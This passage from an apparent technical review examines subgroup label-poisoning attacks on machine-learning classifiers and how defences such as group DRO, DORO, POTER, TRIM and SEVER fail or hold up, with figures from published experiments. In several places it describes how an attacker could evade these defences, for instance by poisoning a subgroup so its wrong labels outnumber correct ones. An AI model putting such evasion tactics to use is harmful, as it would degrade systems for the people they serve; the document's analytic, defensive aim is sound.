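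The correction assumes that the test cases are independent, their labels are right, and the developer can estimate each group's standard error well. It corrects the variance, not the lowest score, so it doesn't identify the failing group. An attack on one group may hardly change the corrected variance. If the true accuracy of one group in 100 fell from 90 to 75 per cent, the true variance would rise by only 0.000225, a tenth of the sampling error that the correction removes.

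### Testing each group separately

To find a failing group, a developer can calculate a confidence interval for each group's score. The simplest method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts about two estimated standard errors from the score. It is unreliable for small groups with very high or low scores. If a model gets all 40 cases right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use, runs from about 91 to 100 per cent.

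*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the same weakness can make a significance test show differences that don't exist, and proposes a Bayesian test for small groups instead. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also found in simulations that Wald intervals contained the true value too rarely, and suggests larger samples or a bootstrap.

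A developer who tests many groups also has to allow for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by that number. With 100 groups and a total risk of 5 per cent, the risk for each group is 0.05 per cent. Suppose the model's usual accuracy of 90 per cent is known exactly. The model then has to score 70 per cent or lower on a group of 40 before the developer can call its accuracy there worse than usual. This test would almost certainly detect a fall in true accuracy to 40 per cent, but would miss a fall to 75 per cent about seven times in ten.

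Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. They also limit the number of tests by comparing each group with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, instead of comparing all pairs of groups. With 100 groups, that means 100 tests instead of 4,950.

None of these corrections works if the developer looks at the results first and then tests only the groups that look bad. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they search trial data for patients whom a treatment seems to harm. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) used simulations to test a bound meant to be right 95 per cent of the time. When the patients had been chosen because their results looked extreme, the bound was right only 14 to 89 per cent of the time. The paper's correction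 raised this to between 83 and 97 per cent. For a classifier, the easiest safeguard is to look for suspicious groups in one half of the test data and measure the classifier's accuracy on those groups in the other half.

Another approach is to combine information from related groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* uses a regression model to do this, so a score for older Black women, for example, can draw on results for other women, other older people and other Black people. This helps if accuracy follows a regular pattern across these attributes. A subgroup attack can break that pattern by reducing accuracy for one combination of attributes and leaving related groups alone, and the regression could then smooth away the damage as if it were noise.

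### Looking for groups that nobody recorded

An attacker who finds subgroups by clustering may choose one that doesn't match any recorded attribute. Even without an attacker, a class can contain distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled, and the model can do badly on some of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

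They described three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them in the test data, but they will miss any kind they don't think of. Someone can instead look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which takes less labelling but depends on that person noticing it. A clustering algorithm can also search for groups, but a person still has to work out what the clusters mean.

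A radiologist studying the mistakes of a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, found a serious failure. Many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had apparently learned to look for the drain. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference that the overall figure of 0.87 did not show.

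Another of their examples resembles an accidental label-flipping attack. In a collection of X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60 per cent of the images with degenerative joint disease had the "abnormal" label. The model's area under the curve was 0.76 for this disease and 0.91 overall. The wrong labels and the disease's subtle symptoms probably both contributed to the difference.

Sohoni and colleagues automated the search. They cluster the examples of each class by the output of an ordinary model's last inner layer, much as an attacker does with ClusterMatch, and use the lowest accuracy on any cluster as an estimate of worst-group accuracy. This should work because a model that does much worse on one part of a class than on the rest must represent that part differently, since identical representations would produce identical answers. The parts are easier to separate when the difference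 in accuracy is larger.

The table compares their estimates with the true figures for three tasks, using models with ordinary training.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | True worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling land birds from water birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Telling digits below 5 from the rest, with few 8s | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Telling blond from non-blond celebrities | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |

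In all three cases, the worst cluster's accuracy gave a better warning than overall accuracy, but it missed much of the harm to blond men. In every training run, one cluster contained at least 88 per cent of the blond men, but they could have made up as little as 14 per cent of that cluster, so the other faces in it may have raised its average accuracy considerably. Features from a separate, pretrained image network gave much purer clusters of blond men and an estimate of 33.9 per cent. For the other tasks, the model's own features generally worked better.

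A developer who uses this method to look for an attack needs correct labels on the test data. If the attacker has corrupted those labels too, the developer can miss the damage, as the lender who checked equalised odds did.

Clustering can also fail because a network learns to ignore differences that don't help with its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) calls this a paradox, because the ignored differences, such as how a hospital took its X-rays, may be the ones that define the failing group. Searching recorded attributes instead avoids this problem but produces many candidate groups. With ten attributes of four values each, there are 7,680 groups defined by three attributes, and most of them will have few members.

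### Testing the search methods

Later methods, known as slice discovery, make more use of the model's mistakes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents each image using a network trained on both pictures and text, then groups images that are similar in content, correct label and model prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings in which they already knew which subgroup the model did badly on. Domino found 36 per cent of these subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23 per cent.

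Some of Domino's settings had wrong labels concentrated in one subgroup, so they are the closest available test of whether slice discovery could find label poisoning. Between 1 and 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, whereas many of the attacks described earlier corrupt at least half of a subgroup's labels. Heavier poisoning might be easier to find because it does more damage, but Domino's settings don't test this. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) has since reported better results than Domino on a public set of 886 slice discovery problems, including those with wrong labels.

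A method can find a group of mistakes without helping anyone understand it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs and describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these photographs than on the object in general. Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35 per cent for a random selection of the detector's mistakes.

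Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were not significantly more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 61 per cent for all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods look for mistakes, so they may show a user 20 failures on snowy photographs even if the model does well on most snowy photographs. For three-quarters of the groups, the three students who saw the same photographs didn't all give the same description.

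The most detailed medical test so far, in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), has similar difficulties. The researchers trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. A simplified version of Domino divided the test images into 15 clusters, and the model's accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 per cent across them. Across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 80 to about 95 per cent.

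The range is wider partly because the method uses the model's predictions to form the clusters. In the worst cluster, the model classified nearly every image as "enlarged", so its accuracy of about 61 per cent just reflects the share of enlarged hearts in that cluster. These images may have nothing else in common, and Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded factor that explained them.

Other clusters were more informative. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10 per cent of enlarged hearts, compared with 47 per cent overall. The difference is large even with a margin of error of about 10 points. But the detection rate also differed by 24 points between two clusters with similar recorded characteristics, and the available records didn't show why.

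### Weighing mistakes by their cost

All the measures so far count mistakes, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the pneumothorax example, the model was weakest on patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. Accuracy gives a missed case the same weight in both groups.

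A developer can correct this by giving each kind of mistake a cost. Let $\gamma_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population. Let $m_g$ be the share of its members who have the condition and whom the model misses, and $f_g$ the share who don't have it but whom the model flags. If these mistakes cost $c_g$ and $d_g$, the average cost per person is

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\,(m_g c_g+f_g d_g).$$

Suppose everyone in a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has the disease, and an attack raises the group's miss rate by 50 percentage points. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points if nothing else changes. If each miss causes 100 units of harm, average harm rises by $0.03\times0.5\times100=1.5$ units per person. The same number of extra false alarms, at 1 unit each, would raise it by only 0.015. An attacker trying to do the most harm would therefore choose a group for which mistakes are more harmful,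 even if another group were somewhat easier to attack.

The costs also determine the best threshold for the model's decisions. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the cheapest policy is to flag anyone whose probability of disease is above

$$\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 1 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent is best only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Bissoto and colleagues used 50 per cent for their comparisons, and at that threshold the model missed about half the enlarged hearts and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the other images. A hospital that deployed the model with this threshold would in effect be treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, even if nobody had decided that they were.

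One threshold may not suit every group. Sohoni and colleagues examined a skin cancer model that seemed very accurate, partly because many images of harmless lesions contained a brightly coloured patch that made them easy to classify. They warn that if a clinic set the threshold to catch a certain share of cancers overall, the model would catch a much smaller share of the difficult cases that needed a biopsy. Poisoning can create the same problem by lowering the scores of everyone in the attacked group.

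### Who sets the costs

The developer often decides how much each kind of error matters without saying so, by choosing a threshold or keeping the preset one. The organisation that uses the model may be better placed to decide, but it may count only its own losses. A lender loses money when a borrower fails to repay, while most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. Doctors can judge the medical consequences of missing a disease, but patients may disagree with them about how much worry and extra testing is acceptable to avoid missing it.

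People can also reasonably disagree about whether the same mistake should be weighted more heavily in one group than in another. A missed diagnosis may do more harm to someone who is unlikely to get a second examination, which is a reason to give it more weight. Someone who thinks the model should count everyone equally might object to any weighting by group.

Averaging harm across people can also let small reductions in harm for many outweigh severe harm to a few. Worst-group accuracy avoids this, but it ignores the size of the group and the seriousness of the mistake. Lum and colleagues conclude that measurements can't settle whether a difference between groups is acceptable, or even whether the developer has compared the right groups. Those judgements depend on how people will use the model.

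A developer can sometimes decide whether to use a defence without agreement on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 970 of them healthy, a defence would prevent 15 missed cases but add false alarms for 5 per cent of the healthy people. That is about 48 false alarms, so the defence is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts the ratio at 20 and someone who puts it at 100 would both accept the defence. If it instead added false alarms for half of the healthy people, the ratio would have to be above about 32, and the two would disagree about whether to use it.

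## Training for the worst-off group when labels are corrupted

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can produce a model that works well overall but badly on a small group. Several methods try to prevent this by giving more weight to the examples the model handles badly. They can work well when the labels are right, but when some are wrong, they tend to give the mislabelled examples extra weight too.

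A common test for these methods is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95 per cent of these images correctly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training reaches an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6 per cent.

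### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and others adapted it to neural networks in 2020. If $\ell_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$, the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\ell_g(\theta).$$

In its simplest form, each training step finds the group with the highest loss and trains only on that group. A smoother version gives each group a weight $w_g$ and updates the weights and the model together:

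$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta_w\ell_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{\eta_w\ell_h(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_g w_g\nabla\ell_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO's weights grow exponentially with the loss. If $\eta_w=0.1$ and one group's loss stays 0.4 above another's, its relative weight grows by about 4 per cent per step, or 55 times over 100 steps. As training lowers that group's loss, the weight shifts to other groups. On Waterbirds with its original labels, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy to 90.6 per cent but lowers average accuracy to 92.7 per cent.

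The method requires a group label for every training example, and it protects only the listed groups, which may not include a cluster an attacker has chosen.

### Methods that don't need group labels

Worst-fraction training, also known as CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss on whichever share $s$ of the examples currently has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, write this quantity in a form that is easier to optimise:

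$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s(\theta)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1s\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell(\theta;x,y)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $t$ is the loss that a share $s$ of the examples exceeds. No group that makes up at least $s$ of the data can have a higher average loss than the share $s$ of examples with the highest losses. Worst-fraction training therefore limits the average loss of every such group, including unrecorded groups.

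Just Train Twice, a method that Liu and others published in 2021, first trains an ordinary model and lists the training examples it gets wrong. A second model then trains on the same data with each listed example repeated. If $E$ is the list and $\lambda$ the number of copies, the second model minimises

$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta).$$

On Waterbirds, many of the first model's errors should be images of birds on unusual backgrounds, which need more weight. Jo, Kim and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 83.8 per cent for this method on the original data.

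### Why wrong labels look like neglected cases

Many defences against poisoning remove examples with a high loss, because a wrong label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Methods for protecting groups on which the model performs poorly instead give these high-loss examples more weight.

A training image that shows a bird on land and has the label "waterbird" could be one of the 56 images of real waterbirds on land in the training data, or it could be an image of a landbird that someone has mislabelled. A model that relies on the background has a high loss on both kinds of image, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone which to keep.

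As the rate of random label errors rises, mislabelled images soon outnumber those in the rare groups. If 10 per cent of the Waterbirds labels are wrong, about 480 images are mislabelled, twice as many as the two rare groups contain together. At 30 per cent, the number is about 1,440. The damage is worse if the developer uses the corrupted labels to assign groups. At 30 per cent noise, the group recorded as "waterbird on land" would contain about 1,090 images, of which only about 39 would show waterbirds.

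Group DRO can also get stuck on a noisy group. Suppose a share $q$ of a group's labels are wrong at random and the model can't memorise them. The lowest average loss it can reach on that group is

$$-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),$$

which is about 0.50 when $q=0.2$. A group with clean labels may have a loss close to zero. The noisy group therefore keeps gaining weight even when the model has nothing more to learn from it.

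Just Train Twice can fail more severely. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong and the first model predicts every true label correctly. The examples counted as errors are then exactly the mislabelled ones. The second round multiplies their weight by $\lambda$, giving them a total weight of $0.1\lambda$, against 0.9 for the correctly labelled examples. If $\lambda$ is above 9, the second model reaches its lowest loss by learning the wrong answers. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, this happens when $\lambda$ is above about 2.3.

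Group DRO may make a subgroup attack easier when wrong labels outnumber correct ones in the subgroup. Raising a group's weight multiplies the weights of its correct and incorrect labels by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. In the idealised group of identical emails, reweighting would therefore change no predictions. But correctly labelled neighbours give real subgroups some protection, and group DRO reduces those neighbours' relative weight. An attacker could also poison one group to draw weight away from another.

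### Tests with random label errors

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested group DRO on artificial data with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. All three groups followed the same simple rule, but they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in one of the large groups. That group's loss stayed higher than the others', so group DRO trained only on it and ignored the two groups with clean labels. On test data, group DRO had a worst-group loss of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, and its learned parameters varied much more between runs.

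The harm was limited because the noisy group still had 360 correct labels and followed the same rule as everyone else. Training only on the noisy group could have harmed the small group much more if the small group had followed a different rule.

Zhai and colleagues ran a similar test on the COMPAS data, with 5,049 people in the training set. On the original labels, worst-fraction training and a related method had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. After that, worst-fraction training and the related method were both accurate and stable. When the researchers randomly flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but the other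 two methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

The added flips are clearer evidence about wrong labels than the removals. Rearrest is hard to predict, so many of the 1,000 people removed may have had correct labels but unexpected outcomes.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from Jo, Kim and colleagues, who flipped each training label with the same probability. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains an ordinary model and then retrains its last layer with more weight on high-loss examples.

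| Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

At 30 per cent, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Just Train Twice did far worse than guessing, as one would expect if the second model had learned the wrong labels. The Just Train Twice figures come from an earlier paper by Oh and others, so small differences from the other rows may reflect a different set-up.

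The damage was smaller on some data. For toxic comments, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2 to 63.3 per cent at 30 per cent noise, while group DRO's fell from 69.0 to 50.1. Jo, Kim and colleagues explain that AFR's settings are chosen on validation data, which favours nearly equal weights when high-loss examples are often mislabelled. This removes most of the loss-based weighting, but AFR still did well because it also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, and the main problem in this dataset is that toxic comments are rare.

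### Discarding the highest losses before reweighting

Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, combines removal with reweighting. In each batch, it ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest loss, then trains on the highest-loss fraction $s$ of the rest. With a batch of 200, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, it ignores the two examples with the highest loss and trains on roughly the next 20. An ignored example stays in the dataset and can count again later if its loss falls.

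This assumes that mislabelled examples have higher losses than rare but correctly labelled ones, and that the developer can choose a suitable $\varepsilon$. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original labels of three datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-fraction training | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
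| CivilComments, toxicity | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on worst-fraction training in every case, though by less than a point on COMPAS. We can't tell from the results how it copes with added label errors. The best model and settings were also chosen using validation data with group labels. A developer who turns to DORO because the groups are unknown wouldn't have those labels.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult when the group that needs protection is small. Blond men make up about 0.9 per cent of the CelebA training images, so a method that discards the worst 1 per cent could discard all of them. In one set of tests, accuracy on the worst group was highest at $\varepsilon=0.005$ and fell when more data was discarded.

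A subgroup attack can also break the assumption that wrong labels have high losses. Once the model starts to fit the poison, the wrong labels have low losses and the subgroup's correct labels have high ones, so DORO would discard the correct labels. This is most likely at poisoning rates above 1, when the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones.

Zhai and colleagues proved a guarantee for training data in which a share $\varepsilon$ comes from an arbitrary source. Let $s$ be the smallest group's share of the clean data, and suppose the average squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$. Then

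$$\text{worst-group loss}\;\le\;\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{s,\varepsilon}(\theta),\;\frac{3\sigma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{s,\varepsilon}$ is the worst-fraction loss after discarding. The bound doesn't assume that the corruption is random, but it says little about most subgroup attacks. The average loss on a group of share $s$ can never exceed $\sigma/\sqrt s$ anyway, and the last term is below this only if $\varepsilon$ is less than about $s/9$. For an attack on the smallest group, that means a poisoning rate below about 0.11. Jagielski and colleagues used rates of 0.5 to 2.

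The proofs also concern the model that minimises DORO's loss, which the training procedure may not find. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that the procedure has no proven limit on its error.

### Restricting which examples can gain weight

Another repair relies on the fact that real groups usually have something in common. Birds on land share a background, whereas a random selection of mislabelled birds has no simple description. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) therefore uses a second model to choose the weights and limits how complicated that model can be.

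For each example, the weighting model receives the label and the output of the main model's last hidden layer, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high weights to examples whose loss is above a threshold and low weights to the rest. A penalty keeps the weighting model simple by limiting either the size of its parameters or how much information about each example it can use. Training alternates between the two models.

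With the original Waterbirds labels, this method's worst-group accuracy was about 86 per cent, similar to Just Train Twice and well above the 75.5 per cent of worst-fraction training. With random label errors added to Waterbirds and CelebA, it clearly outperformed both. The weighting model couldn't pick out the mislabelled examples without memorising them individually, which the penalty discouraged.

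That protection may disappear in a subgroup attack. If the attacker mislabels a cluster found with ClusterMatch, a simple weighting model that sees the representation and the label could easily separate the poisoned points from the rest, and would then give them more weight. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* warns that if the weighting model can cleanly separate mislabelled points, the main model will probably memorise them.

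The paper also proves that estimating the worst-case loss takes less data when the weighting model is simpler. However, those results take the recorded labels as given, so they don't bound the damage that false labels can do.

### Weighting groups by shared progress

Piratla and colleagues keep the group labels but change how a group earns its weight. Their method, common gradient descent, favours the group whose training step would most reduce the total loss over all groups. If $g_j$ is the gradient of group $j$'s loss, it looks for the group with the highest value of

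$$\sum_i g_i^{\top}g_j.$$

This quantity is large when a step that helps group $j$ also helps the others. A smoother version updates the weights gradually, as in group DRO, and scales the gradients so that groups with very large gradients don't dominate.

In the experiment with three groups, this method avoided concentrating on the noisy group. The result was similar in a version with images of handwritten digits, where the method's worst-group accuracy was 88.8 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent for group DRO.

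The method assumes that what a model learns from one group can help it on others. Training on randomly mislabelled data does little to help other groups, so the method should give a noisy group less weight. But for the same reason, it may give less weight to a small group whose correct rule differs from everyone else's. A developer would find it hard to tell that group from one whose labels an attacker had consistently reversed. The method's convergence proof doesn't rule out this neglect, because it concerns the average loss over groups, not the highest.

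### Comparing training data with a trusted reference

POTER, a method from Jo, Kim and colleagues, chooses weights by comparing the training data with a reference set instead of using the loss. The reference set consists of validation images whose class and group labels are assumed to be correct. In the standard test, the Waterbirds reference set contains 599 images from the two rare groups.

POTER turns each image into a list of numbers using a network already trained on general photographs. For each class, it then works out the cheapest way to rearrange the training data so that it matches the reference images. Moving weight between two images costs more the further apart their lists of numbers are. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution gives each training image $i$ a score $f_i$, which measures how the total cost would change if that image counted for slightly more. The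 weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the differences sharper. After some rescaling and a cap on very large weights, the model trains once in the ordinary way.

A landbird labelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it doesn't closely resemble the reference waterbirds. Training images also compete for weight, because optimal transport makes those close to the same few reference images share a limited amount. Weighting images only by their distance from the nearest reference images gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.7 per cent on the original data, compared with 90.9 per cent using optimal transport.

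With random errors in 30 per cent of all Waterbirds labels, POTER's worst-group accuracy was still 85.3 per cent. On CelebA it was 78.2 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for group DRO.

Jo, Kim and colleagues also tested label errors confined to the rare groups, which is closer to a subgroup attack. They compared POTER with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using similar examples and then retrains the model's last layer. They didn't run group DRO in this test. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different shares of wrong labels in the two rare groups.

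| Method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD | 88.1% | 72.6% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| POTER | 90.0% | 86.4% | 82.4% | 78.3% |

At 60 per cent, only about 144 labels were wrong, or 3 per cent of the training set. Spreading ten times as many errors across all the images did much less harm to KNN-RAD, which kept a worst-group accuracy of 68.9 per cent. A developer therefore can't judge the danger from the overall share of wrong labels.

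POTER's good result depends partly on the researchers knowing which groups had label errors. They used a reference set containing only the rare groups when the errors were confined to those groups, and one balanced between common and rare backgrounds when the errors were spread over all the data. A developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which reference set to use.

The method still worked with a small or imperfect reference set. With only about 60 reference images and the original training labels, worst-group accuracy was 89.8 per cent. When the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the reference labels, it fell to 82.5 per cent. But Jo, Kim and colleagues leave open what happens if a subgroup is missing from the validation data, which could easily be true of a small cluster that an attacker has chosen.

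### Proofs and deliberate attackers

Jo, Kim and colleagues prove that POTER's formula gives the unique solution to the weighting problem and that the problem can be solved separately for each class. They give no guarantee about the trained model and state that these results don't bound its error on new data.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result against a deliberate attacker. Their attacker sees the clean training examples and may replace any share $\varepsilon$ of them with anything, so the choice of poison needn't be random. The learner wants a low loss even if the features of future cases shift by a limited average distance $\rho$ in whatever direction hurts most. For models such as logistic regression and linear support vector machines, this is equivalent to minimising

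$$\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;x,y)]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

where $\zeta$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the model's score. The attacker's examples could distort the average that the learner uses at each step. Li and colleagues replace it with an estimate that remains accurate when some of the data are corrupt. Their algorithm's excess loss is then at most proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, provided that the clean features don't vary too much and there is enough data.

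The result doesn't cover neural networks, and it protects against shifts in features, not against failure on a small group. The bound allows most of the excess loss to fall on one subgroup. If that subgroup makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, its excess loss could be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon/\gamma$. At a poisoning rate of 1, $\varepsilon$ roughly equals $\gamma$, so this becomes $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which grows as the subgroup gets smaller.

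The experiments above give even less information about deliberate attacks, because the researchers flipped labels at random. In the test on the rare Waterbirds groups, they put the errors where an attacker might, but still picked the individual images at random. Chang and colleagues' attack on fairness constraints suggests how much the choice of examples could matter, since carefully chosen examples did far more damage than random label flips.

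An attacker who knew about POTER could look for images of landbirds that closely resemble the reference waterbirds and add them with the label "waterbird". These images might get high weights, and if the reference images were public, the attacker could check this before adding them.

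## Detecting, removing and correcting poisoned labels

A developer can look for wrong labels and delete or correct them before the final training run, instead of reweighting the training data. Most methods look for examples that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. But in a subgroup attack, the poisoned examples are consistent with one another and may outnumber the subgroup's correct ones, so a filter can remove the correct examples instead.

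### Nearest neighbours

The defence of Paudice and colleagues compares each training example with its $k$ nearest neighbours. If at least a fraction $\eta$ of these neighbours have the same label, the example gets that label. With $k=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, an email labelled "spam" becomes "legitimate" if seven of its ten neighbours are legitimate. The developer can repeat the process until no labels change.

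When the greedy attack from the same paper flipped a fifth of the labels, a linear classifier with this defence did about as well on breast cancer and spam data as one trained on clean labels, and slightly worse on handwritten digits. Without an attack, the defence slightly increased the error rate, probably because it changed some correct labels. Larger values of $k$ worked better against heavy poisoning. Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using 100 validation examples that the attacker couldn't corrupt.

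The method needs most labels in each neighbourhood to be correct. Suppose a compact subgroup has 20 correct examples and an attacker adds 30 with the wrong label. For each correct example, 30 of the other 49 in the subgroup are then poisoned, so about 61 per cent of its neighbours are likely to be poisoned. With $\eta=0.5$, the defence would usually replace the correct label with the wrong one. If the attacker added only 10 examples, the defence would correct most of them. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that defending against coordinated poisoned points requires more advanced techniques.

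Relabelling can also backfire when the attacker aims at overall accuracy. Bal and colleagues tried it on film reviews with 40 per cent of the training labels flipped. Accuracy was 70.6 per cent with relabelling and 85.8 per cent for the same type of classifier with no defence.

*Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) deletes suspicious examples instead of relabelling them, and measures how close examples are using a preliminary model's outputs. With ordinary label noise, this produced more accurate models than many newer methods. But the preliminary model has already learned from the suspect labels, which matters a great deal when someone has chosen them deliberately.

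### TRIM

TRIM deletes the examples that a model fits worst. The developer has $n$ training examples, including any poison, and decides in advance to remove $m$ of them:

1. Train a model on all $n$ examples.
2. Compute its loss on every example, including any removed in an earlier round.
3. Keep the $n-m$ examples with the lowest loss.
4. Retrain on those, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

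In effect, TRIM looks for a model and a set $I$ of training examples that fit each other well:

$$\min_{\theta,\;|I|=n-m}\;\sum_{i\in I}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Jagielski and colleagues show how TRIM can fail, using logistic regression and artificial data with three subgroups of 20 points each. They add 30 poisoned points to the second subgroup, enough to make the initial model favour the wrong label there. TRIM then wrongly flags the subgroup's real data as poisoned, and retraining without that data makes the damage worse.

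For example, suppose the idealised subgroup of identical examples has 20 correct labels and 30 wrong ones. The first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4, so its loss is about 0.92 on each correct example and 0.51 on each poisoned one. TRIM therefore removes all 20 correct examples, plus 10 others to fill its quota of 30. With only 10 poisoned points, the loss would be about 0.41 on each correct example and 1.10 on each poisoned one, and TRIM would remove the poison.

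More rounds don't solve the problem. Removing the 30 poisoned points leaves 60 points that are consistent with each other, but so does removing the 20 correct ones and 10 from elsewhere. Both sets can have a low loss, so the outcome depends on whether the first model fits the poisoned points or the 20 correct ones better.

### Gradients and internal representations

SEVER looks for examples that pull training in an unusual direction. It computes the gradient $u_i$ of the loss on each example, finds the direction $v$ in which these gradients vary most, and gives each example the score

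$$s_i=\big[(u_i-\bar u)^{\top}v\big]^2,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average gradient. It removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

In logistic regression, an example's gradient grows with the gap between its label and the model's predicted probability. In the idealised subgroup, this gap is 0.6 for the 20 correct examples and 0.4 for the 30 poisoned ones, so the correct examples have the larger gradients. Jagielski and colleagues report that SEVER fails on the artificial data much as TRIM does.

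Spectral signatures uses the same type of score, but $u_i$ is now the output of one of the network's inner layers, and $\bar u$ is the average over examples with the same label. Activation clustering also uses an inner layer's output, but it divides the examples with each label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. Both methods are meant to find backdoors, where the trigger can make poisoned examples stand out from others with the same label. Subgroup poison has no trigger, though its wrong labels might still make it stand out.

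### Tests against subgroup attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested all four methods against their own attack. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know, and allowed at most five rounds. The table shows the target damage, in percentage points, for four badly damaged clusters of face photographs at a poisoning rate of 2. They used the small model and retrained only its last layer.

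| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

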